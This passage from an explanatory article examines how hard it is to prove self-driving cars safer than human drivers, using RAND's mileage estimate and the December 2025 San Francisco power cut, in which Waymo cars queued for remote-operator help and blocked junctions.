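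Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as the average American driver. Waymo's total is only now approaching that distance, and one death would increase the distance required. The crash in Tempe involved a different company's test car and different software, so it can't be used to estimate Waymo's death rate.

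There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets where the company has chosen to operate. But fifty million ordinary miles may include very few conditions that the designers did not expect.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

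According to Waymo, its software accounts for dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, and its cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every 200 minutes on average, and the staff can answer ten requests per minute. Normally about five requests arrive each minute, and cars hardly ever wait. In a power cut, each moving car requests help every 20 minutes. The queue grows until only 200 cars are moving, because those 200 produce the ten requests per minute that the staff can handle. The other 800 wait an average of 80 minutes each.

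Asking an operator made sense for any one uncertain car, but the whole fleet became uncertain at once for the same reason. Similarly, one motor disturbed all the sensors in the earlier example. Testing cars individually, or on a day with only a few broken lights, would not have revealed the problem.

Stationary cars seldom cause police-reported crashes, so a crash comparison would also hardly register the power cut, even though a stopped car could hold up an ambulance. No study has compared the cars with human drivers during the power cut, and some people surely drove badly through the dark junctions. The incident therefore shows that the crash averages do not cover such conditions, but not that people were safer that day.

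Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could pass through dark junctions more decisively.
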